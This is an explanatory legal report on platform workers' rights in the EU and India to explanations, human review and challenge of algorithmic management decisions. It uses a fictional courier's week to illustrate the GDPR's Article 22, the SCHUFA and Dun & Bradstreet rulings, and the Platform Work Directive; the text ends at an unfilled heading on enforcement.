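# Workers' Rights to Explanation, Human Review and Challenge of Algorithmic Management Decisions in India and the European Union

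## What do algorithms decide about workers, and what can a worker demand to know or challenge?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work to people, monitor and rate them, set their pay, and discipline or remove them. It is most common on platforms, which are companies such as Uber, Deliveroo or India's Ola that organise paid work through an app or website. Indian laws also call them aggregators. Warehouses and some other workplaces use similar software, but according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), platforms automate nearly every management task tied to the service they sell.

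Workers often do not know which of their personal data algorithmic management systems use, how their behaviour affects the outcome, or why a decision went against them. Many have nobody to discuss the decision with and no way to contest it. The EU described these problems in the preamble to Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. The EU and several Indian states have passed laws meant to address them, and EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

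### A courier's week

Anita is a fictional courier who delivers food by bicycle for an app. Most of the data in this account of her week come from documents that Wolt, a Helsinki delivery company and part of the American group DoorDash, has published about its own systems.

On Monday Anita logs on and a job offer appears. Wolt's *Algorithmic Transparency*, which describes the system as of February 2024, lists four inputs to that offer: whether the courier is online and free, her location, her declared vehicle, and whether she can take special orders, such as pharmacy deliveries or cash orders. The software offers each job to one courier at a time. Anita sees the restaurant, the drop-off point, the estimated distance and the minimum she will earn, and she has 30 to 60 seconds to accept, depending on the country. If she lets the offer lapse, the software repeats the calculation and picks the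 next courier. Wolt states that refusing a job carries no penalty and does not affect later offers.

The amount on her screen is calculated separately, mainly from the distance to the restaurant and from there to the customer. The weather, the size of the order, a lack of parking or a shortage of couriers at that hour may also change the price. Wolt names these factors but does not give their weights, so if Tuesday's trip pays less than Monday's over the same streets, Anita can only guess why. Couriers in India also report unexplained differences in pay. In *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025*, AICCTU, an Indian trade union federation, writes that workers get different pay for the same duties, and that when a bonus depends on completing a set number of jobs, many find that they are never offered the last one.

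On Wednesday a customer gives her a bad rating over some spilled soup. What follows depends on the platform, and sometimes on her contract. Wolt states that it uses no rating or performance score in its job offers. But in its privacy statement for employed couriers, it says that it evaluates performance from customer ratings and may act on frequent negative feedback. Elsewhere a rating directly decides who gets work. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of Upwork, a freelance marketplace where a "Job Success Score" affects how high a person appears in clients' searches. Workers also can't take their ratings to another platform, which makes it harder to leave.

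On Thursday, Anita faces a fraud check. Platforms have reason to run these checks because some people with the right to work rent out their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors. Wolt may ask a courier for a selfie, which facial recognition software compares with the photo in her identity document. It also uses location data and records of how couriers use the service to detect misuse of accounts. Suppose Anita takes her selfie in a dark stairwell and the software finds no match, an hour after her phone's location jumped across the river and back.

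On Friday Anita cannot open her account. This is deactivation, in which a platform blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, so that she cannot work through it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had done this to them at least once. Nobody has dismissed Anita in the ordinary sense, and she may have no letter and no manager to ring. The company, however, holds a detailed record of her work. Wolt's *Subject Access Request*, a guide for couriers requesting a copy of their data, lists the start and end times of each task, arrivals at and departures from restaurants, the vehicle used, conversations with support staff and every payment.

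### Four things a law can grant

Anita might want four things from the law. *General disclosure* is information for all workers about which automated systems exist and what factors they use. An *individual explanation* gives the reasons for one decision about one worker. *Human review* means that a person with the authority to change a decision reconsiders it. *Contestation* is the worker's right to dispute a decision and get an answer from the platform or from an outside body such as a court or regulator. Statutes often grant several of these in one article, which makes them easy to confuse, but a worker can have one without the others.

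Wolt already discloses general information about its system, and in October 2025 it published the fourth edition of its transparency report, as announced in *Four years of transparency*. Anita can learn from such a report that the app checks faces and locations, but not which check she failed on Thursday, and she cannot test whether the description is true. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, reported in *Wolt* that it could not verify the company's statement that only location and vehicle type determine job offers. A Berlin rider told the organisation that after ten months he was still not sure how the system worked, and he suspected that it gave slow riders fewer orders.

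If the platform accurately tells Anita that her selfie did not match her identity photo, she knows what to answer. But if only software processes her answer, nobody who could lift the block will compare the two pictures. An accurate explanation can also rest on an unlawful rule. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that cut riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. "You missed your shift" would have been a true reason, but the riders needed someone outside the company to challenge the rule.

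Human review without an explanation fails differently, because the worker can't respond to the evidence. An employee opens Anita's file, finds the jump in her location suspicious and upholds the block. Anita never hears about the location data, so she can't explain that her phone loses its signal under the railway bridge. If the company's own review is the last step, she can't challenge even a careless decision.

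Challenging a decision before an outside body removes that last problem, but a worker who hasn't been given reasons has to guess what to argue, and the company holds most of the evidence. The European Union acknowledged this in the directive's preamble, which calls for courts and authorities to have the power to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material.

Some of what the software does to Anita never takes the form of a decision. Suppose she gets her account back but receives a third fewer offers over the next month. She has no specific decision to ask the platform to explain or review, or to contest. Wang points out that an empty calendar can result from falling demand, clients' preferences, a change in the worker's own profile or the platform's intervention, and the worker sees the same result in each case. In 2020, Uber Eats workers blamed unexplained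 changes to the algorithm for their lost income, and when they asked, they learned that there was no "manual control" over who got which task. The directive partly covers such cases. Its preamble treats limits on access to assignments as a restriction of the account, and it extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". The binding article on explanations, though, mentions only "any decision", so whether the right extends that far is open to argument.

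### Why employment status matters

Employees in Europe who face dismissal already have something close to these rights. The European Pillar of Social Rights, a set of principles the EU proclaimed in 2017, includes reasons and reasonable notice before any dismissal, access to impartial dispute resolution, and compensation if the dismissal was unjustified. The self-employed mostly have no equivalent. They work under commercial contracts, and a client who stops sending them work does not normally have to justify it.

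Platforms classify most of their workers as self-employed. The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* gives the share as 93 percent. Many of them still work under close control. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that about 5.5 million platform workers could not set their own hours and pay rates, and that platforms had probably misclassified most of them. In on-location work such as delivery and ride-hailing, 38 percent of workers were at risk of misclassification, compared with 15 percent in online work. Workers who challenged their status in court usually won, though the results were uneven, and in most member states going to court was the only way to challenge it. The Commission put the cost at between 300 euros in Germany and 5,000 euros in Ireland, a lot for people who often earn less than the minimum wage.

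The directive makes such cases easier to win. Where the facts indicate direction and control, the law will presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. This does not help the genuinely self-employed or anyone who has not yet brought a case. Data protection law can cover both groups because it protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, whatever the contract. For the same reason, the directive gives rights to disclosure and human oversight to both employed and self-employed platform workers, but reserves health and safety protection and collective consultation for employees. However, the directive's article on explanation and review excludes some self-employed people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

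Gig workers in India find it harder to be recognised as employees. The Code on Social Security, passed in 2020, defines them as people who earn outside a traditional employer–employee relationship, which places them outside most labour law. Older case law is more generous. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that whoever has economic control over workers' subsistence, skill and continued employment is in fact their employer. AICCTU argues that a fair application of the courts' tests would cover a substantial proportion of platform workers, but concedes that few of them could survive a long legal battle. PRS Legislative Research's *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2025* records that the Karnataka High Court has treated Ola drivers as employees because the company controlled fares, routes and the devices in the car.

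The state laws leave the question unsettled. PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for legislators, objects that Karnataka's definition depends on how a person obtained the work, so it may include people who are really employees. AICCTU objects that the law does not recognise platforms as employers, though AICCTU accepts that workers can still bring claims under other labour laws.

Europe and India have taken different legal routes. Europe relies on data protection and labour rules: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and now the Platform Work Directive. Indian states have passed laws that combine social security with some rights over automated decisions, starting with Rajasthan in 2023, followed by Karnataka and Bihar in 2025. Welfare boards with government, worker and platform members run these laws. A worker with a blocked account, like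 Anita, would therefore go to different bodies in Bengaluru and Berlin. The International Labour Organization adopted a global convention on platform work in June 2026, but no country had ratified it by early November.

### How many people this affects

Two estimates of the number of platform workers, 28 million and 43 million, dominate the European debate. The first, 28.3 million, comes from a survey for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment and includes about 6 million people on on-location platforms and 22 million on online ones. The second is the same study's forecast for 2025 if the EU did nothing. No count has confirmed the forecast, but later sources treat it as fact. The Council of the EU prints the two numbers side by side as 2022 and 2025, the European Labour Authority's *Undeclared work and bogus self-employment in the platform economy* presents 43 million as the estimated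 figure for 2025, and Simet and Bacciarelli, writing on 1 December 2026, state that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

Other surveys give much smaller numbers. Eurostat's *Employment statistics* (2023) reports a pilot in 16 EU countries and Norway, in which 3.0 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had done at least one hour of platform work in the past year, even though the definition included selling goods online and renting out rooms. Only 1.0 percent had delivered food or other goods, and about a fifth of all the platform workers had done any platform work in the past month. Zwysen's *Internet and platform work survey* (2022) put the 2021 total at 15.6 million, or 5.6 percent, of whom 4.3 million earned at least half their income or worked at least 20 hours a week this way. On the population base those figures imply, the Commission's 28.3 million would be about 10 percent.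 Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026) concludes from representative surveys that platform work makes up 2 to 5 percent of EU employment, about as much as temporary agency work, and that is the safer range to use.

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 online platform workers and found that 43 percent worked under "comprehensive control", a mix of intensive surveillance, game-like incentives and restricted autonomy. The survey used a convenience sample, so the share may not hold for online workers in general, let alone for couriers.

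NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, estimated that India had 7.7 million gig workers in 2020–21 and projected 23.5 million by 2029–30, or 4.1 percent of all workers. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 puts the number at about 12 million for the 2025 financial year, ThePrint reports. That figure apparently rests on data from the Indian Staffing Federation, an industry body, according to Angel One's *Economic Survey Urges Policy Action on Gig Workers' Pay and Platform Regulation* (2026). If both estimates are right, the workforce grew by roughly 12 percent a year between them and would have to grow by about 14 percent a year after that to meet the projection.

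About 1.2 million gig workers were registered on e-Shram, the central government's database of informal workers, in late June 2026, according to a labour ministry official cited by Xflow, a payments company. That was up from just over half a million the previous December, but only a tenth of the Economic Survey's estimate.

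## What protection does EU data protection law give against automated decisions?

Anita can rely on the GDPR whatever type of contract she has, but it has no special rules for platforms, so a delivery app has the same duties as a bank or a phone company. The two most important court rulings on automated decisions are about credit scores. Articles 13 to 15 set out what a company must disclose, and Article 22 restricts the decisions themselves.

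### Information about the logic

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people how it uses their data, even if they do not ask. Article 13 applies to data collected from the person herself, such as Anita's selfie, and Article 14 to data from elsewhere, such as her customer ratings. Under Article 15, Anita can also ask for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to answer.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require companies that make automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers to disclose this and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the expected consequences for the person. A privacy notice gives this information in general terms. A response to an Article 15 request must address the case of the worker who asked, though the EU's highest court only settled this in 2025.

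The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22, so companies can argue that they do not have to explain the logic of other decisions. The right to a copy of the data does not have this limit. If Anita's platform persuades a regulator that a person blocked her, she can still get her location records and ratings, but she may have to work out for herself how they led to the block.

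### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. A platform therefore has to comply even if no worker objects.

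Losing an account, and the income that comes with it, is clearly a significant effect. Smaller decisions are harder to classify. Under joint guidelines on Article 22 that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in February 2018, an effect is significant if it can seriously change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude them from something, such as a job opportunity. Losing one delivery to another courier probably isn't significant by this test, but missing out on offers for months might be.

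The ban has three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A platform with thousands of couriers would probably rely on the contract, arguing that it cannot check everyone for fraud by hand. But under the guidelines, necessity depends partly on whether a less intrusive method would work, and having an employee briefly compare two photographs is an obvious candidate. According to the GDPR's preamble, legislation may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, so the platform would need to point to an actual law. Consent is the weakest exception in a courier's case, because it must be freely given and she may lose her work if she refuses.

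The GDPR also gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, such as the facial data from Anita's selfie. A solely automated decision may rest on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. If software blocked Anita solely because two faces did not match, the platform could not rely on its contract with her to justify the block.

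Where the contract or consent exception applies, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU has confirmed that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum safeguards. These safeguards apply after the decision has been made. The company normally has a month to respond to a request for human intervention, a long time for someone who lives on weekly payouts, and Article 22 does not require it to reopen her account in the meantime. The GDPR also does not set out the grounds on which a platform may remove a worker. If the company rejects her challenge, she can complain to the data protection authority. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can challenge that decision in court, which must review it in full.

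### When an employee clicks "confirm"

Nearly all of this protection depends on the word "solely". Suppose the software flags Anita's account, and an employee with 200 flags to clear that afternoon clicks "confirm". If the click makes this a human decision, the ban no longer applies. Anita loses her Article 22 rights to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, and the platform can argue that it need not explain the logic. It is easy to read the law this way. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's data protection authority, describes processing as automated where a company carries it out "without human intervention".

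The joint guidelines reject the literal reading. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it. Human oversight must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

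For the employee with 200 flags, this means asking whether he is allowed to lift a block, whether he can recognise a false mismatch, and whether he opened the two photographs and the location record before he clicked. The guidelines do not bind courts, which may apply a different test. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has put the idea into statute. The wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22a*, requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

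Workers have difficulty proving that a review was a formality. The best evidence would be how long staff spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, but only the platform has those records. The records can also be ambiguous. If staff confirm 99 flags in 100, they may be careless, or the software may be accurate. A data protection authority can demand the records. The Dutch authority concluded that Uber had blocked drivers by fully automated decisions and fined it nearly 825 million euros, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

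### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

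The Court considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court held to be broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed for the score. Third, it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that it did, relying on the German court's finding that lenders "draw strongly" on the score, so a poor one almost always leads to a refusal. SCHUFA was therefore making automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibited unless an exception applied.

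The Court also considered the effect of treating only the lender's refusal as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates a score. Companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The ruling's reach depends on how strongly a lender relies on the score, which is a question of fact. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, observes that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the Court settled this by relying on the German court's description. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a lender that overruled the score in a third of cases would present a different question.

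SCHUFA fits platform work closely where an outside firm supplies the identity check or fraud score and the platform acts on it almost automatically. It fits less well where the platform's own software makes a recommendation and its own staff approve it. The Court's point about the missing explanation does not apply there, because a single company has all the information. Its concern about circumvention still applies, because a recommendation that staff nearly always follow affects the worker much as a decision would. A court could treat this as an automated decision by extending SCHUFA or simply by applying the guidelines' test to the staff.

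### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding, and lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR contained such a right. The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a phone operator refused CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, and in 2019 a federal court agreed that the firm's explanation was inadequate. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It then sent nothing further, and when CK tried to enforce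 the judgment, the Vienna city authorities ruled that the firm had done enough.

CK challenged this too, and the next court appointed an expert to determine what information the firm had to give her. The expert's list included the data the firm had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The firm was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

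The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced, because someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it. However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and concisely enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, since most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, and left that judgment to the national court.

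Anita's platform could probably meet this standard in a few sentences, though a message about "suspicious activity" would not be enough. The platform could tell her that the software found no match between Thursday's selfie and her identity photo, that it also took into account the jump in her phone's location, and that a matching selfie would have kept her account open. She would then know to mention the dark stairwell and the railway bridge.

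The word "actually" matters because an explanation can be clear but false. The Court held that if the real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the firm had to explain the difference. She could also demand the real profile, since the right of access covers data that a company generates about a person. A courier could ask for her fraud score in the same way, but she can't easily test the explanation against other people's results, because those are their data. The remedy is also slow, as the ruling came more than five years after CK had won in the federal court.

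### The argument for secrecy

Platforms have reasons for not publishing everything. Someone who rents out his account could avoid detection more easily if he knew how closely a selfie has to match the photo on file, or how many odd location readings trigger a check. Honest workers may also adapt to a formula. Drivers who learn exactly when a shortage raises pay can log off together to create one. A rival could copy a pricing or dispatch system that was expensive to develop. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a pricing formula could well qualify. Uber and Ola both cited secrecy when drivers took them to court in Amsterdam.

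These arguments are much stronger for thresholds and weights than for the reasons behind one decision. Telling Anita that her selfie failed reveals little, since anyone who had lent the account to a friend would already know whose face was in the picture. The CJEU's standard partly reflects this difference. It does not require platforms to disclose the formula, so they can often give an adequate explanation without revealing anything secret.

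When a person's right to an explanation conflicts with trade secrets, a company can no longer refuse just by invoking secrecy. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance in this way. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Under the GDPR's preamble, respect for trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

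This leaves the decision to a neutral body, but only if the worker gets that far. The platform still chooses what to leave out of its first answer, and a courier who receives an incomplete one may not realise that anything is missing. The Court also did not say how authorities should weigh fraud prevention against a worker's interest in knowing the case against her. Its ruling concerned trade secrets and third parties' data, so a platform can still argue before a national authority that disclosing a particular detail would help fraudsters.

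### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a bill that amends the GDPR and several other digital laws. This bill is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Article 22 now starts from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the proposal would describe them as allowed under certain conditions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that this moves away from a general ban. The proposal would also widen the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even where a person could have taken the decision. This second change is more serious for Anita. She now has a good argument that full automation was not necessary, because an employee could have compared the photographs,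 and she would lose that argument.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. By March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi had reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. A Council note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the compromise leaves the wider contract exception in the preamble, as guidance on what "necessary" means, and so does a Council draft from May (2026). A preamble does not bind courts, but they do use it to interpret the articles, so platforms could gain much of what the Commission intended.

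The bill would also affect workers' requests for access to their data. The Council's first compromise, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), shows that the Commission wanted to treat an access request as abusive if the person uses it for purposes other than protecting her data. Many workers use access requests to get evidence for a dispute over pay or dismissal. The May draft instead requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, but one of its examples is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A platform facing a lawsuit might try to use that against a courier.

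The Commission also proposed to repeal the regulation that protects business users of online platforms, including some self-employed workers whom the Platform Work Directive's rules on explanation and review do not cover. The February compromise would keep the regulation's provisions on suspensions and complaints until 2032. By April the Council planned to amend the regulation and remove some of its articles in stages.

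The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that talks between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own. The present Article 22 continues to apply until a deal takes effect.

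## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require?

Under the Platform Work Directive, it matters much less whether a decision was "solely" automated. Its chapter on algorithmic management, Articles 7 to 15, covers both decisions made by software and decisions that software only supports. Anita therefore keeps her rights even if an employee clicked "confirm" on her block, because the software at least supported the decision.

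The GDPR applies directly to companies throughout the EU. A directive instead requires governments to pass national laws by a set date, and workers then rely on those laws. These laws may give workers more protection than the directive does, but not less.

### Who the directive covers

A company counts as a platform if it provides a service at least partly through an app, website or similar means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The definition excludes holiday rental sites, sites for reselling second-hand goods and, according to the preamble, sites that only advertise people's services. The Directive applies wherever the company is based and whichever country's law the contract names, as long as people do the work in the EU.

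Articles 7 to 11 cover self-employed people as well as employees, with one exception, but Articles 12 to 14 cover only employees, whom the directive calls "platform workers". It calls the wider group "persons performing platform work". Anita could use the presumption of employment to be classed as a platform worker, but for contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date. Governments do not have to apply it in tax, criminal or social security cases.

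Some couriers have a contract with a subcontractor rather than with the platform. Article 3 requires governments to give them the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly, where appropriate by making both companies liable. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call subcontracting a structural problem in German food delivery and favour a ban on it. According to the preamble, a platform also keeps its duties when an outside firm runs its software, so it could not avoid them by blaming the supplier of a faulty face check.

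### Which data a platform may not use

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations, including those with colleagues or union representatives
- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will use a fundamental right, such as the right to strike
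- infer sensitive facts, such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, health, union membership or sexual orientation
- identify a worker by searching for her face or other biometric data in a database.

These bans apply from the start of recruitment, and they extend to automated systems whose decisions affect workers only slightly.

Anita's platform can still ask for a selfie, because the Directive's preamble distinguishes searching a database for a face from comparing a face with a photo the same person supplied earlier, and leaves the comparison to the GDPR. The platform may track her location while she is online but must stop when she logs off. When it looks for rented accounts, it can check whether the person holding the phone is Anita, but the ban on inferring migration status means it can't use her language settings or working pattern to guess whether she has a residence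 permit.

The European Union also states in the directive's preamble that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data. This almost rules out using consent to justify solely automated decisions based on facial data, which the GDPR can otherwise allow.

### What a platform must disclose

The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks of high-risk data processing. Article 8 of the Platform Work Directive classes all platforms' automated monitoring and decision systems as likely to be high-risk, so every platform that uses them must do an assessment. The platform must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the finished assessment to the representatives. Article 8 does not give individual workers a right to a copy.

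Article 9 sets out the general information that platforms must disclose. For monitoring systems, the platform must state what it monitors, including customer ratings if it uses them, as well as why and how it does so and who receives the data. For decision systems, it must list the kinds of decision involved, the data and main factors used, and the relative importance of those factors. It must also explain how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the decisions, and give its grounds for blocking accounts or refusing payment.

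The requirement to state relative importance goes beyond Wolt's 2024 transparency report, which gave no weights for the factors in couriers' pay. Article 9 does not require platforms to disclose the formula, and a platform could probably comply by stating that distance counts most, then the shortage of couriers, then the weather. The article has no exception for trade secrets, but the word "main" gives platforms some room to leave out minor factors.

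Workers automatically get a short version of this information, covering only the systems that directly affect them. If they ask, the platform must provide a detailed version covering all relevant systems. Workers' representatives receive the detailed version automatically, and national authorities can request it.

Article 9 also lets workers take their data with them, including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide a free tool for this and send the data directly to another company if the worker asks. The new platform does not have to take the ratings into account, so a courier with five years of good reviews may still be treated as a newcomer.

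### Which decisions a person must take

Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Article 10 has none of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, consent or authorising laws, so the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR would not let a platform automate deactivations. It also has no exception for short or urgent blocks, so a platform that wants to block accounts for suspected fraud at night needs somebody on duty to make the decision.

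The directive does not define what it means for a person to take a decision, so a platform could argue that clicking "confirm" is enough. But the same article requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. A court would probably reject the platform's argument, because requiring a person to decide would achieve little if that person could approve 200 account blocks without reading them. The court would still have to determine, as under the GDPR, how much attention each case received.

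The scope of "restrict" is also unclear. If it includes limits on access to assignments, as the preamble suggests, a person should have taken any decision that cut Anita's offers by a third. The platform would reply that its software ranks couriers for every order and nobody could approve each ranking. A court might distinguish between a system that marks down a particular courier and one that sends her less work because there are fewer orders. To use that distinction, Anita would have to find out which had happened.

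Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including whether those decisions treat people equally. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results, which workers can also request. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or breaches of workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent them in future, which may include changing the system or switching it off.

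### Explanations, reasons and review

Article 11 entitles workers to an individual explanation of "any decision taken or supported by an automated decision-making system". The directive defines these as systems that take or support decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions on access to assignments and the price of individual assignments. The significance test therefore seems to apply to the system, not to each decision. Anita has a good argument that she can ask why a single delivery went to another courier, although losing one delivery probably affects her too little to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR.

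The directive's duty to explain a decision also seems to apply regardless of how much the software contributed to it. The SCHUFA ruling applies only where someone relies strongly on a score, but under the directive a platform whose staff often overrule the software still owes an explanation.

The platform must give the explanation without undue delay and in plain language, either orally or in writing. The platform must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. That person needs the authority "necessary to exercise that function". Since the function is to discuss and clarify, this authority might not include the power to lift a block.

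Platforms must give written reasons for more serious decisions, whether or not the worker asks. These include blocking an account, refusing to pay for work, changing someone's contractual status and any other decision affecting the essential terms of the contract. The worker must receive the reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Anita should therefore find out on Friday why her account is closed, rather than waiting up to a month, as the GDPR allows.

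She can then ask the platform to review the decision, or a representative can ask on her behalf where national law allows. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its paragraph on review does not state that a person must carry out the review, or that the reviewer must be someone other than the person who made the decision. The preamble does refer to human review, and a person must at least have made the original decision to block her. The directive does not require the platform to reopen her account while she waits.

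If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of taking it, whereas the deadline for replying to a review request runs from the request. Suppose the platform blocks Anita on 4 December and she asks for a review on 14 December. The platform has until 28 December to reply, but any correction is due by 18 December. The paragraph on correction does not mention a request, so on a literal reading a platform must find and correct its own unlawful decisions even if nobody complains. The preamble sets no fixed limit for correction. A national law that counted the two weeks from the worker's request would give the platform more time than the binding text allows.

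If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation, and in every case it must take steps to avoid similar decisions.

The duty to correct applies only to decisions that infringe a right. The preamble gives labour rights, freedom from discrimination and data protection as examples. An employee can rely on dismissal law, which Article 11 leaves in place. A self-employed courier has fewer rights to rely on, since the directive, like the GDPR, does not list acceptable grounds for removing her. If the software mismatched Anita's face, she can argue that the platform used inaccurate data about her. If the platform closed her account because it wanted fewer couriers in her district, she would be told the true reason but might have no remedy.

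Article 11 excludes "business users", whom Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 defines as people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their business. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app might qualify. A courier is less likely to, because customers order from the app and do not choose her. The binding text excludes business users from the whole article, including explanations and written reasons, although the preamble states only that the regulation's own provisions on human review should prevail for them. Articles 7 to 10 still protect them, so only a person may decide to close the cleaner's account.

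The main time limits in Articles 9 to 11 are:

| What the platform must do | When |
|---|---|
| Tell applicants about automated systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment starts |
| Give workers the short general disclosure | By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Give representatives the detailed disclosure | Before using a system, before relevant changes, and on request |
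| Explain a decision | Without undue delay |
| Give written reasons for a block or similar decision | By the day it takes effect |
| Reply to a request for review | Within two weeks of receiving it |
| Correct a decision that infringes rights | Within two weeks of taking it |
| Evaluate the effects of automated decisions | At least every two years |

### Safety and consultation for employees

Article 12 requires a platform to assess whether its software could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, check whether its safeguards are adequate, and take preventive measures. The platform may not use the software in a way that puts undue pressure on employees or endangers their health. This ban would clearly apply to a delivery app that shortens the expected time for each trip until riders run red lights. The platform must also set up channels for reporting violence and harassment.

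Under Article 13, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before making decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated systems. Consultation is an exchange of views and gives the representatives no veto. They may choose an expert if they need help understanding the system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country concerned, it must pay for the expert, within reason. "Workers" most naturally means employees here, so a platform with 5,000 self-employed couriers might not have to pay. Where there are no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform the employees directly in writing.

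Under Article 15, representatives of self-employed people can obtain the impact assessment, the detailed disclosure and the evaluation results, and can request reviews, but only on data protection matters.

### How the rules are enforced

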